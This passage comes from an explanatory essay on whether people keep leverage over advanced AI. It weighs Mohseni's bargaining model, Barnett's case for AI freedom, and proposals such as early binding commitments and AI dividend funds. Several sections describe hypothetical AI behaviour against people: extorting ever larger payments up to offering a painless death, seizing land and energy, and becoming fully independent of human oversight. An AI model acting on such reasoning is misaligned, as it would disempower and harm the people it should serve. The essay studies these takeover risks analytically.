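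Owning property might protect people who no longer have work. Mohseni describes the economist Robin Hanson's view that people could live on income from their property if AI systems respected the law. But this would only help people who own property, and the law would have to keep protecting it after they had lost their other leverage. Kulveit and colleagues mention that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to industrialists.

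### Whether AI would have a reason to harm people

Matthew Barnett, who favours legal rights for AI, argues that people may become safer as they lose influence. In the discussion following his 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he accepts that AI systems might eventually find it easier to harm people, but thinks it would also become "less important to do so". Hunter-gatherers could not defend themselves against a modern state, but they rarely obstruct anyone's plans, so few people have a reason to attack them.

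Wild animals are a less comforting comparison, because people destroy their habitats without meaning to harm them. Barnett thinks people would do better because they can negotiate and trade, and may be able to enhance their own abilities. AI systems may also develop norms that protect weaker parties, since each system can expect more advanced ones to overtake it eventually.

Mohseni compares people to horses. Once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half, without any hostility or attack from people. People differ from horses in that they can have children without an AI's permission, as long as they can still afford food and land.

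A critic in the same discussion accepts Barnett's point that both sides usually prefer a deal to a fight, but thinks the deal could amount to extortion. AI systems could demand payment to leave people alone, then demand more as people's position weakened, until the AI systems offered them only a painless death. Barnett replies that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. He admits that he has not fully defended this claim.

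Mohseni designed his model to test this claim. He agrees with Barnett in the case where the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, because people then lose nothing when talks fail. But if the AI wants the same land and energy as people do, more wealth overall does not guarantee that people keep enough of it.

In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could describe a world in which people received less than 1 per cent of all income but lived very well. In Mohseni's model with $s = 100$, a 1 per cent share would leave people exactly as well off as before AI. Whether people received that share would depend on the AI's reasons for allowing it.

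A contributor to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online discussion, argues that a very powerful AI could spare people while giving up almost nothing, so even a tiny preference for or against them would decide whether it did. This seems to conflict with Mohseni's claim that near-perfect alignment might be necessary because the two make different assumptions about what is at stake. If people needed only a trillionth of the resources, his formula would require almost no alignment from an AI with a capability of 100, but again about 0.61 from one with a capability of a trillion.

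The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people's needs, as a share of all resources, would shrink faster than the AI's use for resources would grow. They might if the AI could spread beyond Earth. But such an AI could also block the sunlight that people need while collecting energy for itself, even without intending to harm them.

### Keeping people's leverage

Mohseni recommends measuring how much AI systems depend on people, as well as what the systems can do. Governments could ask how long data centres would keep running, and AI research would continue, if people stopped working on them. The answers would give earlier warning than capability tests, but governments would still have to work out how to respond.

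Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that developers should build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Their examples include models that small businesses can adapt to their own knowledge, and displays that help people direct AI systems quickly. They expect people to remain useful for at least a few years, because tasks that are vague or depend on local knowledge are harder for AI to learn.

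Their estimate now looks less secure. They cited METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. On the trend at the time, AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has since put the doubling time for task length at roughly four months, compared with about seven months on the earlier trend. At that rate, it would take about four years instead of seven.

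Governments could also require that humans make important decisions, tax income from AI or forbid AI systems to own property. A ban on ownership would rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein want to grant. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit reduces output, the more companies gain by evading it, and the further countries that enforce it fall behind those that don't.

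A limit that kept people artificially necessary for ten more years could still be very valuable if they spent the time learning to verify alignment. But the limit would become more expensive every year that AI improved, so it seems unlikely to last.

People's ability to harm the AI could last longer. If the AI were fully independent, people would need to be able to destroy a fraction $1/s$ of its output, so growth would help here too. With $s = 4$ they would have to threaten a quarter of it, and with $s = 100$ only 1 per cent. A means of disabling a fixed fraction of the AI's chips would also remain effective as output grew, while a threat to destroy a fixed amount would weaken.

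But people would have to be willing to carry out the threat, and doing so would hurt them too if they relied on the same systems.

### Making binding commitments early

Mohseni advises people to bind AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. West Germany is an encouraging precedent because it accepted limits in the Coal and Steel Community before it had recovered its strength. But West Germany still needed its partners afterwards, whereas a fully independent AI would not need people.

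Once people have lost their leverage, something else has to enforce any commitment an AI made to them earlier. Mohseni observes that this must be either another AI, which would itself have to care about people, or a constraint inside the AI that made the commitment. He counts such a constraint as a form of alignment. So an early commitment still requires alignment, but it may be easier to build an AI that reliably keeps one agreement than one that cares about human welfare in general.

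Commitments by the people who control AI would be easier to arrange. A country could set up a fund that owned part of its AI companies and paid every citizen a yearly dividend, much as Alaska's oil fund pays the state's residents. If it did this before those companies became its main source of revenue, citizens could still use their votes and their work as leverage when negotiating the terms. A later government could break the agreement, but people already receiving the payments would have a strong reason to resist.

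### Spreading control of chokepoints

Drago and Laine fear that a few companies or governments will control AI and not need anyone else. They want to spread the technology widely and oppose plans to put it under a single authority, including an international body with the power to pause development. Since widely available AI could also help someone start a pandemic or attack computer networks, they propose defences such as screening synthetic DNA orders and using AI to rewrite insecure software.

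Spreading AI among many owners would make it harder for one group to dominate the rest. It would also make AI harder to halt, and the power to halt it is one of the main sources of leverage in Mohseni's model. Drago and Laine, who criticize the idea of a central authority, mostly fear the people who would run it, while a supporter who wants a pause may be more afraid of the AI.

Spreading control of what AI needs across many countries could weaken people's leverage over AI. If many countries built their own chip factories and competed for customers, no single government could abuse its position, but the AI could buy from whichever country asked for the least in return. People would keep more leverage if many countries shared control of a single supply and agreed on when to withhold it. Those countries would also have to agree on how to share the benefits, or the ones with the factories would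 be tempted to make their own deal with the AI.
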